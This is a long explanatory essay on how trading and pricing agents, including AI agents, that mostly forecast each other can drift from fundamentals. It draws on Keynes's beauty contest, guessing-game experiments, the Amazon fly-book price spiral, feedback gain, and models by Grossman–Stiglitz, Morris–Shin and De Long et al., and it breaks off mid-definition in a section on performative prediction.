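# When AI agents mainly model each other rather than the underlying world

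## What it means for agents to predict each other

Mutual prediction occurs when many agents each try to forecast what the others will do. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, a fund or a computer program. Markets have always involved some mutual prediction, because a share is worth to its holder whatever the next buyer will pay. Programs now do a good deal of it too. Trading programs try to anticipate other traders' orders, bidding programs in advertising auctions adjust to rival bids, and AI systems built on large language models have begun to trade with one another.

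A share price is supposed to reflect the cash the company will earn, an advertiser's bid is supposed to reflect what a customer is worth, and a recommended song is supposed to be one the listener likes. The underlying fact in each case is the *fundamental*. *Second-order prediction* is forecasting what other agents will do or believe, rather than the fundamental.

Researchers disagree about what happens when AI agents mainly predict each other. Some expect prices to still reflect the underlying facts. Others expect outcomes to stop tracking the facts, or expect the agents to gradually start keeping prices high without ever agreeing to do so. Still others think the prediction matters less than how similar the agents are. The disagreement depends on a few ideas, most of which predate AI agents.

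### Keynes's newspaper contest

John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that professional investors do not correct the public's mistakes, even though they know more than the public, because they use their skill to predict how the market will value a share in three months or a year, slightly before everyone else does. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth 30 and can buy it for 25, but expects it to trade at 20 in three months. Buying it today makes no sense, even if the estimate of 30 is sound.

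Keynes compared this to a newspaper competition of his time. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. To win, a reader has to predict the other entrants' picks, whichever faces she finds prettiest herself. The others want the prize too, so she can't just pick the faces she thinks most people find prettiest. She ends up, in Keynes's words, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He called this the third degree, and believed that some people practised the fourth and fifth.

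Keynes thought that professionals could play the game among themselves, without a supply of fools. They could all know that the valuation has no long-term basis, so long as each expected to get out in time. He took seriously the objection that a patient investor who ignored the game and studied the companies would end up with everyone's money. He granted that such investors exist, and that it makes a vast difference to a market whether they or the game-players predominate. But he thought the odds were against them. Long-term forecasting is harder than guessing the crowd. It also takes more money, because prices can move the wrong way for a long time and an investor who has borrowed heavily cannot wait. And a committee that manages other people's money will forgive a conventional failure sooner than an unconventional one. Keynes based all of this on observing markets rather than on measurement,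 and the later literature has had to check it.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists adapted the contest for the laboratory by replacing the faces with numbers. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins the prize.

A player who expects the others to pick at random should guess 33.3, which is two-thirds of the average random pick of 50. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 should guess two-thirds of that, which is 22.2. The next two steps give 14.8 and 9.9, and further steps approach 0. Economists call these steps levels of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players, and so on. If everyone chooses 0, nobody can do better by switching, so 0 is the game's equilibrium.

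Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people over four rounds. First-round guesses averaged between 36 and 37, so the winning target was about 24. Almost all the guesses fitted between level 0 and level 3. A player who had reasoned to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. Players do best in this game when they reason roughly one step further than the others, and going five steps further is worse than going two.

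Guesses then fell quickly towards 0 in the later rounds, but Nagel found no increase in the depth of the players' reasoning. They kept reasoning a step or two from a starting point that the previous round had lowered. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) report in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* that later experiments confirmed these results, including three newspaper contests in Germany, Spain and Britain with thousands of entrants.

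A player's guess alone does not establish their level of reasoning. A guess of 33 may reflect a low opinion of the other players or a failure to work out the game. Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked players' eyes to see which numbers they considered before choosing, and found that some apparent level-1 and level-2 players were cleverer than their guesses suggested, because they were adapting to the limited reasoning they expected from everyone else. Other players do fail to work out the game. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Yet Sonnemans and Tuinstra cite an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which fewer than 10% of students and only about a third of professionals chose it. The same ambiguity applies to language models, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) is an example of recent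 work that assigns them levels.

Unlike Keynes's contest, the two-thirds game has no fundamental to estimate. Keynes's readers could have judged for themselves which face was prettiest, but in the two-thirds game the right answer is two-thirds of the average guess, so studying anything other than the players will not improve a guess. Because the game involves only second-order prediction, it is well suited to studying how people model each other, but it is a poor guide to whether a market will find the value of a railway.

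### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011, two pricing programs showed what can happen when each program's only visible input is the other's output. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 classic of developmental biology that was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

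Eisen watched the page and worked out the two rules. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut bordeebook. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed to charge more.

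Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each round, so it doubles roughly every three days. Eisen recorded bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 early on, and eight rounds at 1.268 bring that to $23.7 million, which is where the price peaked on April 18. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) gives the same peak, $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's program lowered its price to $134.97 in response. At the same rate of increase, the two programs would have returned to the peak in about seven weeks.

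Bordeebook's rule was based on a crude assumption that the book could be obtained at the other seller's price, but neither program was forecasting in any rich sense. Eisen and his friends could soon predict both prices to five significant digits, and began to wonder how someone might exploit that.

### Feedback gain and anchors

The number 1.268 is an example of a *feedback gain*: the average number or size of the further reactions that one reaction sets off. Call it g. Suppose some outside event pushes a price up by one dollar, and the agents respond to that with a further g dollars. They then respond to their own response with g² dollars, and so on. The total is

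1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), provided g is below 1.

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the first push, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. At 1 and above, the sum has no finite value, and the process continues until something outside it intervenes. Most of the danger is close to 1, where a small change in how strongly agents respond greatly changes the result.

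People who study markets sometimes estimate this quantity by counting events instead of dollars. They fit a model in which each price change temporarily raises the chance of more price changes. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) defines the gain in that model, g, as the average number of follow-on events per event. When g is below 1, each outside event produces 1/(1 − g) events on average, counting itself, so g is also the share of events that earlier events set off. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) put g above 0.7 from 2007 onwards, attributing more than 70% of price movements to the market's own activity. This estimate comes from one model over windows of ten to thirty minutes, and it describes the markets of that period.

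A gain below 1 means that a process will settle, but it doesn't determine where. If bordeebook had asked for a margin of only 0.1%, the gain would have been 1.001 × 0.9983, slightly under 1, and the two programs would have slowly lowered the book's price towards zero, which is no better an estimate of its value than $23 million. The booksellers lacked an *anchor*, meaning any force that ties the agents' collective outcome back to the fundamental. Fifteen used copies were listed at ordinary prices on the same page, but neither program's rule used those prices.

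Sonnemans and Tuinstra put gain and anchor into one equation:

target = constant + gain × average guess.

In the two-thirds game the constant is 0, so the only resting point is 0. In a simple asset market the constant comes from the dividend, and the price rests at constant/(1 − gain), which is the asset's fundamental value. Their experiments held the fundamental at 60 and varied the gain. Groups of six people forecast a price for fifty rounds while a computer turned their average forecast into the actual price.

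| Setting | Constant | Gain | Resting point | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds game | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Guesses converged within four or five rounds |
| Asset market, strong feedback | 2.86 | 0.95 | 60 | Prices kept missing 60 |
| Asset market, weak feedback | 20 | 0.67 | 60 | All six groups converged fast |
| Amazon booksellers | 0 | 1.27 | None that attracts | $23.7 million |

Sonnemans and Tuinstra tried to stabilize the strong-feedback market with a winner-takes-all prize, then with the same prize and the exact price formula disclosed to everyone. Neither brought prices to 60, and several players destabilized their own markets with forecasts near 1,000. Lowering the gain worked, partly because errors then shrink faster. If everyone forecasts the last price, a gain of 0.67 leaves about 2% of an initial error after ten rounds, while a gain of 0.95 leaves about 61%. Both markets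 had an anchor, but in the strong-feedback market its pull was too weak to overcome the players' habit of following each other. The weak-feedback market did require an interest rate of 50% per round, which no real share offers. Sonnemans and Tuinstra suggest that strong feedback is the better model of speculative markets, and weak feedback of markets where investors care mostly about dividends.

An anchor can also depend on how long agents stay in the market. In the laboratory markets of *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, prices converged to the fundamental value when investors held the asset to the end and collected its dividends. When investors left early and received the going price instead, that price could be almost anything. The asset had a fundamental value in both cases, but investors' own earnings depended on it directly only when they held the asset to the end.

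### Three things that are easy to confuse

People often conflate three conditions when they discuss automated agents: agents may predict each other, they may rely on the same or very similar models or data, and their actions may change the data they learn from. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

- **Prediction alone.** Strangers play a single round of the two-thirds game with sealed guesses. Each is modelling the rest, but they reason to different depths, and nobody learns from the result because there is no second round.
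- **Resemblance alone.** Two farms run their irrigation from the same faulty weather forecast and leave their fields dry on the same day. Neither system takes any account of the other, and watering a field does not change the forecast.
- **Altered data alone.** A music service with one recommendation program puts a song in front of more listeners, counts the extra plays, and updates its estimate of how much people like the song. No second agent is involved.

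The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People often propose making populations of AI agents safer by running them on different models. That would make the agents less alike, but it would not have helped in the case of *The Making of a Fly*, where the two sellers were already following different strategies.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the Federal Reserve system, model a fleet of AI agents in which each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average behaviour to its own. This multiplies the effect of a shock that hits the whole fleet by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. But a constant λ creates no system-wide risk by itself, because independent shocks to individual agents average out across a large fleet before the multiplier acts on them.

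The result changes if λ rises under stress, for instance because agents defer more to their peers when time is short. The whole fleet then moves together even though its members run on entirely different models and experience no common shock. Nagaraj and Lee call this rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They also note that such a fleet is hard to supervise because, from the outside, agents that are responding to each other can look very much like agents that share a flaw.

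## The view that predicting other agents keeps prices informed

According to a long-standing view in financial economics, agents that mostly predict each other can still produce accurate prices, because anyone can profit by trading against a predictable mistake. Suppose a trading program overpays for a certain share every Monday. Other programs can learn to sell to it on Mondays, which lowers the Monday price until they no longer profit. They can do this without any information about the company, because they only need to predict that the price will fall back by Tuesday.

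### Speculators who lose money

Milton Friedman made an early version of the argument in his 1953 essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates". At the time, governments fixed the values of the major currencies, and some people worried that speculators would make those values unstable if markets set them. Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, calls the essay one of the two most influential articles of the period on exchange-rate systems.

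The blog post *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarises Friedman's argument that speculators who buy a currency when it is undervalued push it towards its fundamental value, while those who sell it when it is undervalued and buy it when it is overvalued lose money and soon have to leave the market. Suppose the fundamental value is 100. To push the price away from 100, a speculator has to buy when it is already above 100 or sell when it is already below. Someone who buys at 110 and sells at 90 loses 20 each time. The traders who remain are those who stabilise the price. The same would be true of programs, since the argument depends only on which traders run out of money.

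The weak step in this argument is the assumption that speculators who destabilise a price lose money. A speculator can profit from a bubble by buying an asset worth 100 at 105 and selling it at 120. The purchase helps to push the price away from 100, and the speculator still makes 15.

*Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* (Ljungqvist, 1993) gives a different counterexample. In its model, speculators steady the exchange rate when shocks to a country's money supply are temporary, but make it more volatile when shocks to money growth persist, by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. This counts against Friedman's claim about stability more than against the view that prices stay informed, because selling a currency that is going to keep weakening makes a justified fall happen sooner.

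### A forecast that uses itself up

Friedman's argument needs time for losing traders to leave. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, describes a faster mechanism, which he calls self-defeating predictability. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a share trades at 100 and a public forecast, correct on average, puts it at 102 next week.

1. Anyone who buys at 100 expects to gain 2. The proposition assumes that this gain is not a reward for bearing risk.
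2. Since nothing offsets the gain, every trader who sees the forecast wants to buy more.
3. Their buying raises today's price. At 101 the expected gain is 1, which still attracts buyers.
4. The buying stops at 102, where the expected gain is zero. The forecast of 102 is still right, but nobody can make money from it.

The condition about risk matters because predictable profit disappears only when it comes without extra risk. Shares have earned more than cash on average, and anyone can forecast that they will do so again, but people who hold them also bear the risk of a crash. The extra return persists because people take that risk in exchange for it.

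Noguer i Alonso calls the argument an "equilibrium heuristic" because it assumes that traders can expand their positions without friction. In practice, large orders move prices against the trader who places them. Suppose each share bought raises the price by a fixed amount, and only one trader has spotted the gap of 2. She makes the most money by stopping when the price reaches 101, because buying more shares would cost her more than they bring in. If n traders compete for the same gap, each allowing for the others' purchases, they leave 1/(n + 1) of it, so one trader leaves half and nine leave a tenth. The view therefore depends on many traders competing without holding back their purchases.

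Even when the mechanism works perfectly, it removes predictable profit without necessarily making the price accurate. It brings the price to 102 because traders expect next week's price to be 102. Whether 102 is a good estimate of the company's value depends on what next week's traders are doing and whether anyone has studied the company.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

A trader who spends money studying a company has to earn it back. A 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, which Noguer i Alonso describes, helps to explain how. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a share is worth either 90 or 110, with equal probability. One trader knows which, and buys one share if it is worth 110 or sells one if it is worth 90. Another trader buys or sells one share at random, perhaps because he has savings to invest or bills to pay. A dealer sees only the two orders combined and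 sets the price at her best estimate of the share's value.

If both traders buy, the dealer can infer that the share is worth 110. If both sell, it must be worth 90. If one buys and the other sells, she learns nothing and sets the price at 100. So half the time she gets the value exactly right by studying only the traders. Second-order prediction is useful here because it gets the traders' information into the price.

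The informed trader profits only in the other half of cases, when she gains 10 by trading at 100, so her average gain is 5. If research costs more than that, she won't do it. If the random trader doesn't trade, the informed trader's order reveals everything she knows. She then gains nothing, and she won't do research however little it costs. Dow and Gorton explain in a dictionary entry that theorists introduced "noise traders", people who trade for reasons other than information, to solve this problem.

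*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) presents the problem as a paradox. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could get the results free by looking at the price. But if nobody did research, prices would reveal nothing and someone could profit by starting, so neither situation can last.

Their way out is a market in which prices are partly informative. Some traders pay a cost c to learn part of what an asset will return. The rest see only the price, though they have learned from experience how prices relate to returns. They can't read the researchers' findings off the price exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or a small supply. As more traders do research, prices become more informative and each researcher earns less. The numbers settle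 where researchers, after paying for their research, do no better than everyone else. At that point,

share of the discoverable information missing from the price = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that research can reveal, divided by the variance of the part that nobody can know in advance. If n = 1 and a × c = 0.05, the price fails to reflect about 10.5% of what research could reveal. Halving c, the cost of research, reduces that to about 5%.

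The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. If more people trade at random, prices become less informative at first, but research becomes more profitable, so more traders do it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. This result is probably the view's best theoretical support. It suggests that if a market fills up with agents who ignore the fundamental, the reward for studying it rises until enough agents study it.

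Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conjectures in general, and verified them only for one type of attitude to risk and normally distributed returns. Their model also assumes that noise is random, so it does not cover agents that copy each other's trades and can buy because the price has risen.

The paradox also limits this view. Agents who only read prices rely on the agents who do research, and in equilibrium do just as well as them, which keeps the number of researchers down. As research becomes more precise, the price in the model becomes almost perfectly informative while the fraction of traders doing research falls towards zero. A market made up almost entirely of agents reading each other can therefore be very accurate, but its accuracy depends on a small number of researchers. In the model, these researchers all see the same information, and it is always correct. Trading also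 falls towards zero as research becomes more precise, because almost everyone ends up with the same beliefs.

### Evidence from the early years of computer trading

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) tested whether fast trading programs help or harm price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards fundamental value. According to the 2013 working paper, the NASDAQ stock exchange identified 26 high-frequency trading firms and supplied their trades in 120 US stocks during 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in large stocks and 18% in small ones.

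Brogaard and colleagues used a statistical model to split each stock's price, second by second, into a permanent part and a temporary error, and compared both with the direction of the firms' trading. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by the firms came with a rise of 0.21 basis points in the permanent part, or about a fifth of a cent on a $100 share. The firms also tended to buy when the temporary error made the price too low and sell when it made the price too high. Both patterns held on the most volatile tenth of days, when most of the effects were larger.

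This is what the view predicts, but the firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead. Brogaard and colleagues point out that if the information was about to become public anyway, the benefit to society may be small, or even negative once the losses of slower traders are counted. They also don't know how other traders would have behaved without the firms. "Permanent" is an imperfect stand-in for the fundamental, because the model was fitted to one trading day at a time and a bubble that took months to burst could look permanent. The study is good evidence that the firms corrected brief errors, perhaps in some cases by anticipating other traders' orders, but weak evidence about whether prices matched what the companies were worth.

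Currency trading is a cleaner test because, among three currencies, two exchange rates determine what the third should be. If a euro costs $1.25 and a dollar buys 120 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. If it sells for 150.03 yen instead, a trader can turn $1,250,000 into a million euros, then into yen, then back into $1,250,250. The trader makes a profit of 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) without needing an opinion about any of the three economies.

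*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened to such opportunities when programs entered this market. Its data came from EBS, an electronic platform on which banks and funds traded euros, dollars and yen. Between late 2003 and the end of 2007, the share of trading volume with a program on at least one side rose from almost nothing to about 60% for the euro-dollar and dollar-yen pairs and about 80% for euro-yen. Opportunities worth at least 1 basis point were present about 0.5% of the time in 2003 and 2004, and 0.03% in 2007.

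Other things changed over those years too, so Chaboud and colleagues estimated cause and effect minute by minute, allowing for trading volume, volatility and long-term trends. Opportunities usually existed for only one or two seconds per minute, and a typical increase in the programs' share of trading reduced that by about 0.2 seconds. The estimate relies on the assumption that programs and opportunities affected each other in the same way throughout the period.

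The programs also seem to have acted alike. If programs did half of the trading and orders met at random, a quarter of trades would have a program on both sides. Chaboud and colleagues found that programs traded with each other less often than random matching would imply, which suggests that many of them were trying to make the same trade at the same moment. People acting alike could produce the same pattern, though Chaboud and colleagues think this less likely. The arbitrage opportunities disappeared faster when the programs acted more alike. This similarity had no detectable effect on excess volatility, which Chaboud and colleagues measured by whether one five-second price move helped to predict the next.

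That result is an average, which could hide a few bad days. Chaboud and colleagues describe one in an earlier version of the paper. On August 16, 2007, the yen rose sharply against the dollar around 6 a.m. and again around noon, New York time. Both times, programs as a group were aggressively selling dollars for yen, while human traders' orders were nearly balanced. After noon, human traders began buying dollars and partly reversed the move. Many observers blamed funds that had borrowed cheaply in yen and were all rushing to repay. Over the two years that version covers, more program trading was still associated with slightly lower volatility, if anything.

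The data in the two studies end in 2007 and 2009, and they provide little evidence about agents that learn as they trade or that run on language models. They do show that a market's short-term pricing errors can shrink while it comes to depend heavily on programs, many of them doing the same thing.

### Arbitrage with limited money and time

The main objection is that the traders who are supposed to correct prices can run out of money first. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument in 1997 under the name "limits to arbitrage". Keynes had raised the same difficulty with his share that is worth 30, costs 25 and will trade at 20 in three months. Suppose an investor correctly values the share at 30 and buys 16 of them at 25, using $100 of her own and $300 she has borrowed. When the price reaches 20, her shares are worth $320, which leaves her $20 after the debt. Her lender may well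 make her sell, which would push the price further from 30.

Noguer i Alonso accepts this and includes a survival condition in his account, under which a strategy is viable only if the chance of reaching the point where lenders or clients pull out is small enough for them to tolerate. He replies to the objection that the view is only that no trader can expect further profit after accounting for trading costs, borrowing and risk, so a mispricing may persist if it is too slow or too expensive to exploit.

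The reply saves the proposition by weakening it from "prices stay close to the fundamental" to "nobody can cheaply profit from the difference", which is much less reassuring because the difference might be large. Suppose a market is overpriced by 20% and the gap will close over ten years. Betting against it earns about 2% a year, in a market whose yearly ups and downs are around 15%. A trader would need over 400 years of data to confirm an edge of that size at ordinary levels of significance, by Noguer i Alonso's own formula for how long it takes to detect a steady return. Traders get thousands of chances to learn about an error that corrects itself in three seconds, which helps explain why the evidence for the view is best at short horizons.

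Cheaper research should help, since prices in Grossman and Stiglitz's model become more informative as the cost of information, c, falls. But a program that can value companies well at almost no cost still has to borrow money to trade, and its lenders won't wait longer for a trade to pay off just because the program found the right value sooner.

### What would count against the view

Noguer i Alonso says that a strategy would weaken his thesis if it were public, worked on a large scale, kept working, carried no risk and still made money after all costs. He would not count small effects, profits from private information, or patterns that vanish once people trade on them. He also wants very strong statistical evidence, to allow for the many strategies that researchers try and discard. For a strategy whose average yearly return above cash is 0.8 times its volatility, that would take about 51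 years of data. These conditions make the thesis fairly hard to refute even if it is false.

The view can also be tested in more practical ways. Friedman's argument would be in doubt if traders who push prices away from the fundamental kept earning as much as those who push them back, even after losing traders had had time to leave the market. Grossman and Stiglitz's mechanism would be in doubt if fewer agents did research and pricing errors grew, but research did not become more profitable. The high-frequency data would also have counted against the view if they had shown the firms buying when prices were temporarily too high.

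The fundamental value is known in laboratory markets, but they can test this view only if people can bet against each other's mistakes. In Sonnemans and Tuinstra's strong-feedback experiments, prices kept missing the known value of 60. This may not count against the view, because players could only submit forecasts, so a player who saw that the others were wrong could not take a larger position against them. A fairer test would let some players do this, give them enough money to wait, and see whether the price still stayed away from 60.

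## The view that mutual prediction separates outcomes from fundamentals

Many economists and computer scientists expect mutual prediction to pull outcomes away from the facts, even when the agents are well informed and reason correctly. They share Keynes's worry that investors study each other instead of companies, and have modeled how far outcomes drift and under what conditions. In most of these models, agents earn more by acting much like the others or shortly before them.

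### Staying close to the truth and to the crowd

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a numerical version of Keynes's contest that, unlike the two-thirds game, has a fundamental, a true value that affects the agents' scores. A large number of agents each choose a number. They lose points for being far from the true value and for being further from everyone else's numbers than the other agents are. The second penalty has weight r, between 0 and 1, and the first has weight 1 − r. Guessing the crowd is zero-sum, so the group as a whole benefits only when agents are close to the true value.

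An agent's best choice is

number = (1 − r) × her estimate of the truth + r × her estimate of the average number.

So r is a feedback gain, and 1 − r is the strength of the anchor to the truth. If everyone knew the truth, they would all choose it, however large r was. When they have to estimate it, their choices can differ from it.

Each agent sees a public report, which everyone else also sees, and a private estimate, which nobody else sees. Both equal the truth plus a random error. The precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Call the precision of the public report a and that of a private estimate b. An agent who cared only about the truth would give the public report a weight of a/(a + b). But the report also helps her to guess what the others will choose, because they have all read it. In equilibrium she gives it more:

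weight on the public report = a/(a + b(1 − r)).

The private estimate gets the rest. The table shows the results when a = b = 1.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on the public report | Error variance of the average number | Mean squared error of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, but the error in the public report does not, because everyone relies on the same report. The variance in the third column comes entirely from that shared error, and it more than triples as r rises from 0 to 0.9.

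Beliefs about beliefs explain why this happens. Suppose the truth is 60, the public report gives 70, and the agents' private information is as precise as the report. Their estimates of the truth then average 65. Their estimates of that average come to 67.5, the next step gives 68.75, and further steps approach 70, because each step halves the weight on private information. When r is 0.9, these higher steps matter a lot, so the average choice is about 69.

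The outcome can move only as far as the public report, so it can't be much worse than the report. The effect also reverses if agents want to differ from each other. Morris and Shin find that such agents rely too much on their private information. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) studies a broader class of economies and likewise finds that a motive to match others makes agents more sensitive to public information and raises overall volatility. Real traders have both motives. A trader who has spotted a mispriced share earns less if others spot it first, but once she owns the share, she wants them to agree with her before she sells.

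Morris and Shin also point out that agents who mostly want to match each other have less reason to pay for private information. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model the result is the opposite, because the reward for research rises when fewer agents do it.

### The dispute over public information

The model became known for a surprising result: a more accurate public report can make the group worse off, because agents rely on it even more heavily. Some people took this as a warning to central banks not to reveal too much. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that shares the original's title, showed how rarely it applies. A small improvement in the report does harm only if

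a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, at r = 0.75, so private estimates would have to be over eight times as precise as the public report. That seems unlikely when a central bank spends far more than any private agent on collecting and analysing data. Svensson also compared having the report with having none. The report helps if a is greater than b(2r − 1), which is always true when the two precisions are equal. In the example with r = 0.9, an agent's mean squared error is 0.83 with the report and 1 without it.

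In their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but add two qualifications. First, when r is close to 1, the report is worth publishing only if it is almost as precise as the private estimates (at least 90% as precise at r = 0.95). Second, the original model assumes that public and private errors are independent, which is false if everyone has absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. In one of their examples, a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which contains some of the mistake that private agents are already making, or a cruder estimate that avoids it. In one plausible setting, the best estimate is twice as precise as the crude one but leaves agents with a mean squared error of 0.39 instead of 0.35. In the setting Svensson prefers, less of the shared mistake enters the bank's data, and the best estimate does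 much better than the crude one, with an error of 0.20.

Morris and colleagues also worry that a central bank looks to markets for information while trying to shape what market participants believe. The more it succeeds in shaping those beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" in the markets.

Svensson is right that the model gives little reason for secrecy. But the dispute is about whether to improve the report, and it doesn't affect another result, that agents' errors grow as r grows for any given quality of information.

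### Prices as beliefs about beliefs

Morris and Shin assume that agents want to match each other. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, show that something similar can happen when traders only want to make money. In their model, an asset trades for several rounds and then pays out its fundamental value. Each trader buys in one round and sells in the next. She knows the public forecast, past and current prices, and a private estimate. Random changes in supply keep the price from fully revealing the fundamental value.

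Traders in the last round care about the payout, so the price reflects their average belief about it. Traders in the round before care about the last round's price, so they must forecast that average belief. The price in the first round is therefore the average belief about the next round's average belief, and so on up to the payout, with an adjustment for risk and supply.

This chain of expectations would reduce to a single expectation if all traders had the same information, because the forecast a person expects to make tomorrow is the one she makes today. That rule doesn't hold for averages across people who know different things, and each extra link in the chain gives more weight to public information, as in Morris and Shin's model.

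Suppose the public forecast is 100, the true value is 120, and public and private information are equally precise. In the limiting case where traders are so risk-averse that they learn almost nothing from prices, the average trader values the asset at 110 in every round. With three rounds, the average prices are 102.5, 105 and 110, and the asset then pays 120. Until the last round, the price is further from the true value than the average trader's estimate is. Its steady rise could also look like the momentum that researchers find in real share prices.

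Traders normally learn something from prices, which narrows the gap. Allen and colleagues prove that an average gap remains in every round except the last, though it shrinks toward zero as traders become indifferent to risk or their private estimates become perfectly accurate.

Much of the effect comes from the short holding period. In a two-round version with very noisy supply, traders who hold until the payout bring the average price to 110 in both rounds. The laboratory markets without dividend anchors showed a similar contrast. Allen and colleagues reply that some traders in any real market will need to sell early. *Dynamic Trading and Asset Prices: Keynes vs. Hayek* finds that even with long-term investors, prices can predict the fundamental better or worse than the average opinion does, depending partly on how persistent the noise trading is.

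These models support a fairly modest version of the view. On average, the price moves in the right direction but too slowly, and the final payout still influences it. Explaining a price that overshoots the fundamental requires some other mechanism.

### Buying ahead of traders who follow the price

*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, working paper 1989, journal article 1990) describes speculators who profit by pushing a price away from its fundamental value. They exploit *positive-feedback traders*, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

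In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a share trades at 100. Speculators know in round one that it is worth 110, and everyone else learns this in round two. Value investors sell one share for every dollar that the price is above their estimate of the share's value, and buy back if the gap narrows. In round two, positive-feedback traders buy half a share for every dollar that the price rose in round one.

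- **No speculators.** The price stays at 100 in round one, so the positive-feedback traders have no rise to follow. When the news arrives, the price goes to 110 and stays there.
- **A few speculators.** They buy six shares in round one, which raises the price to 106. The positive-feedback traders respond by buying three shares in round two. When the speculators sell all six of theirs, the price settles at 113, giving them a profit of at least 7 on each share.
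- **Many speculators.** More of them buy in round one until the profit from reselling disappears. The price is then 120 in both rounds, twice the rise that the news justified.

The speculators know exactly what the share is worth, but they make its price less accurate in round two. De Long and colleagues conclude that having more such speculators can make prices more volatile around the fundamental value.

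This breaks the link in Friedman's argument between making money and steadying the price. The speculators who helped drive the price to 113 gain, while the positive-feedback traders lose 3 on each share they buy at that price. Friedman's argument still partly holds, because the speculators will have nobody to exploit if the positive-feedback traders run out of money and aren't replaced. But traders with mistaken beliefs don't always run out of money. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models traders whose erratic beliefs deter better-informed traders from betting heavily against them. The erratic traders earn higher expected returns because of the risk they create.

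The overshoot also depends on when trading stops. Suppose the example has a third round, and the positive-feedback traders always respond to the latest price change. Without speculators, they follow the news, so the price goes to 110 in round two and 115 in round three. With many speculators, competition removes every predictable price change between rounds. The positive-feedback traders then have no rise to follow in the last round, and the price stays accurate at 110 throughout. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) generalises the original model with more trading dates and an extra signal, and gives conditions under which speculation stabilises prices and others under which it destabilises them. So De Long and colleagues refute the claim that profitable speculation must stabilise prices, but they don't show that it usually destabilises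 them.

### When a forecast changes the fundamental

So far the fundamental has stayed fixed while the agents guessed at it. The investor George Soros emphasised that beliefs can also change the thing they are about, which he called *reflexivity*. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "meme stock" companies, which took advantage of inflated expectations to sell new shares at inflated prices. Suppose a company has a million shares with $10 of value behind each, and enthusiasm lifts the price to $30. If it sells another million shares at $30, each of the two million shares now has $20 behind it. The overpricing has doubled the fundamental value per share, at the expense of the people who bought the new shares. Studies that estimate how many price changes set off further price changes measure something narrower,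 since those changes may not affect the company.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) express this idea mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

When the data change, developers usually retrain the model on the new data. The new model then changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles on a *performatively stable* model, meaning one that is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that it does whenever

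ε < γ/β.

- **ε (epsilon)** is the sensitivity of the world: the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model.
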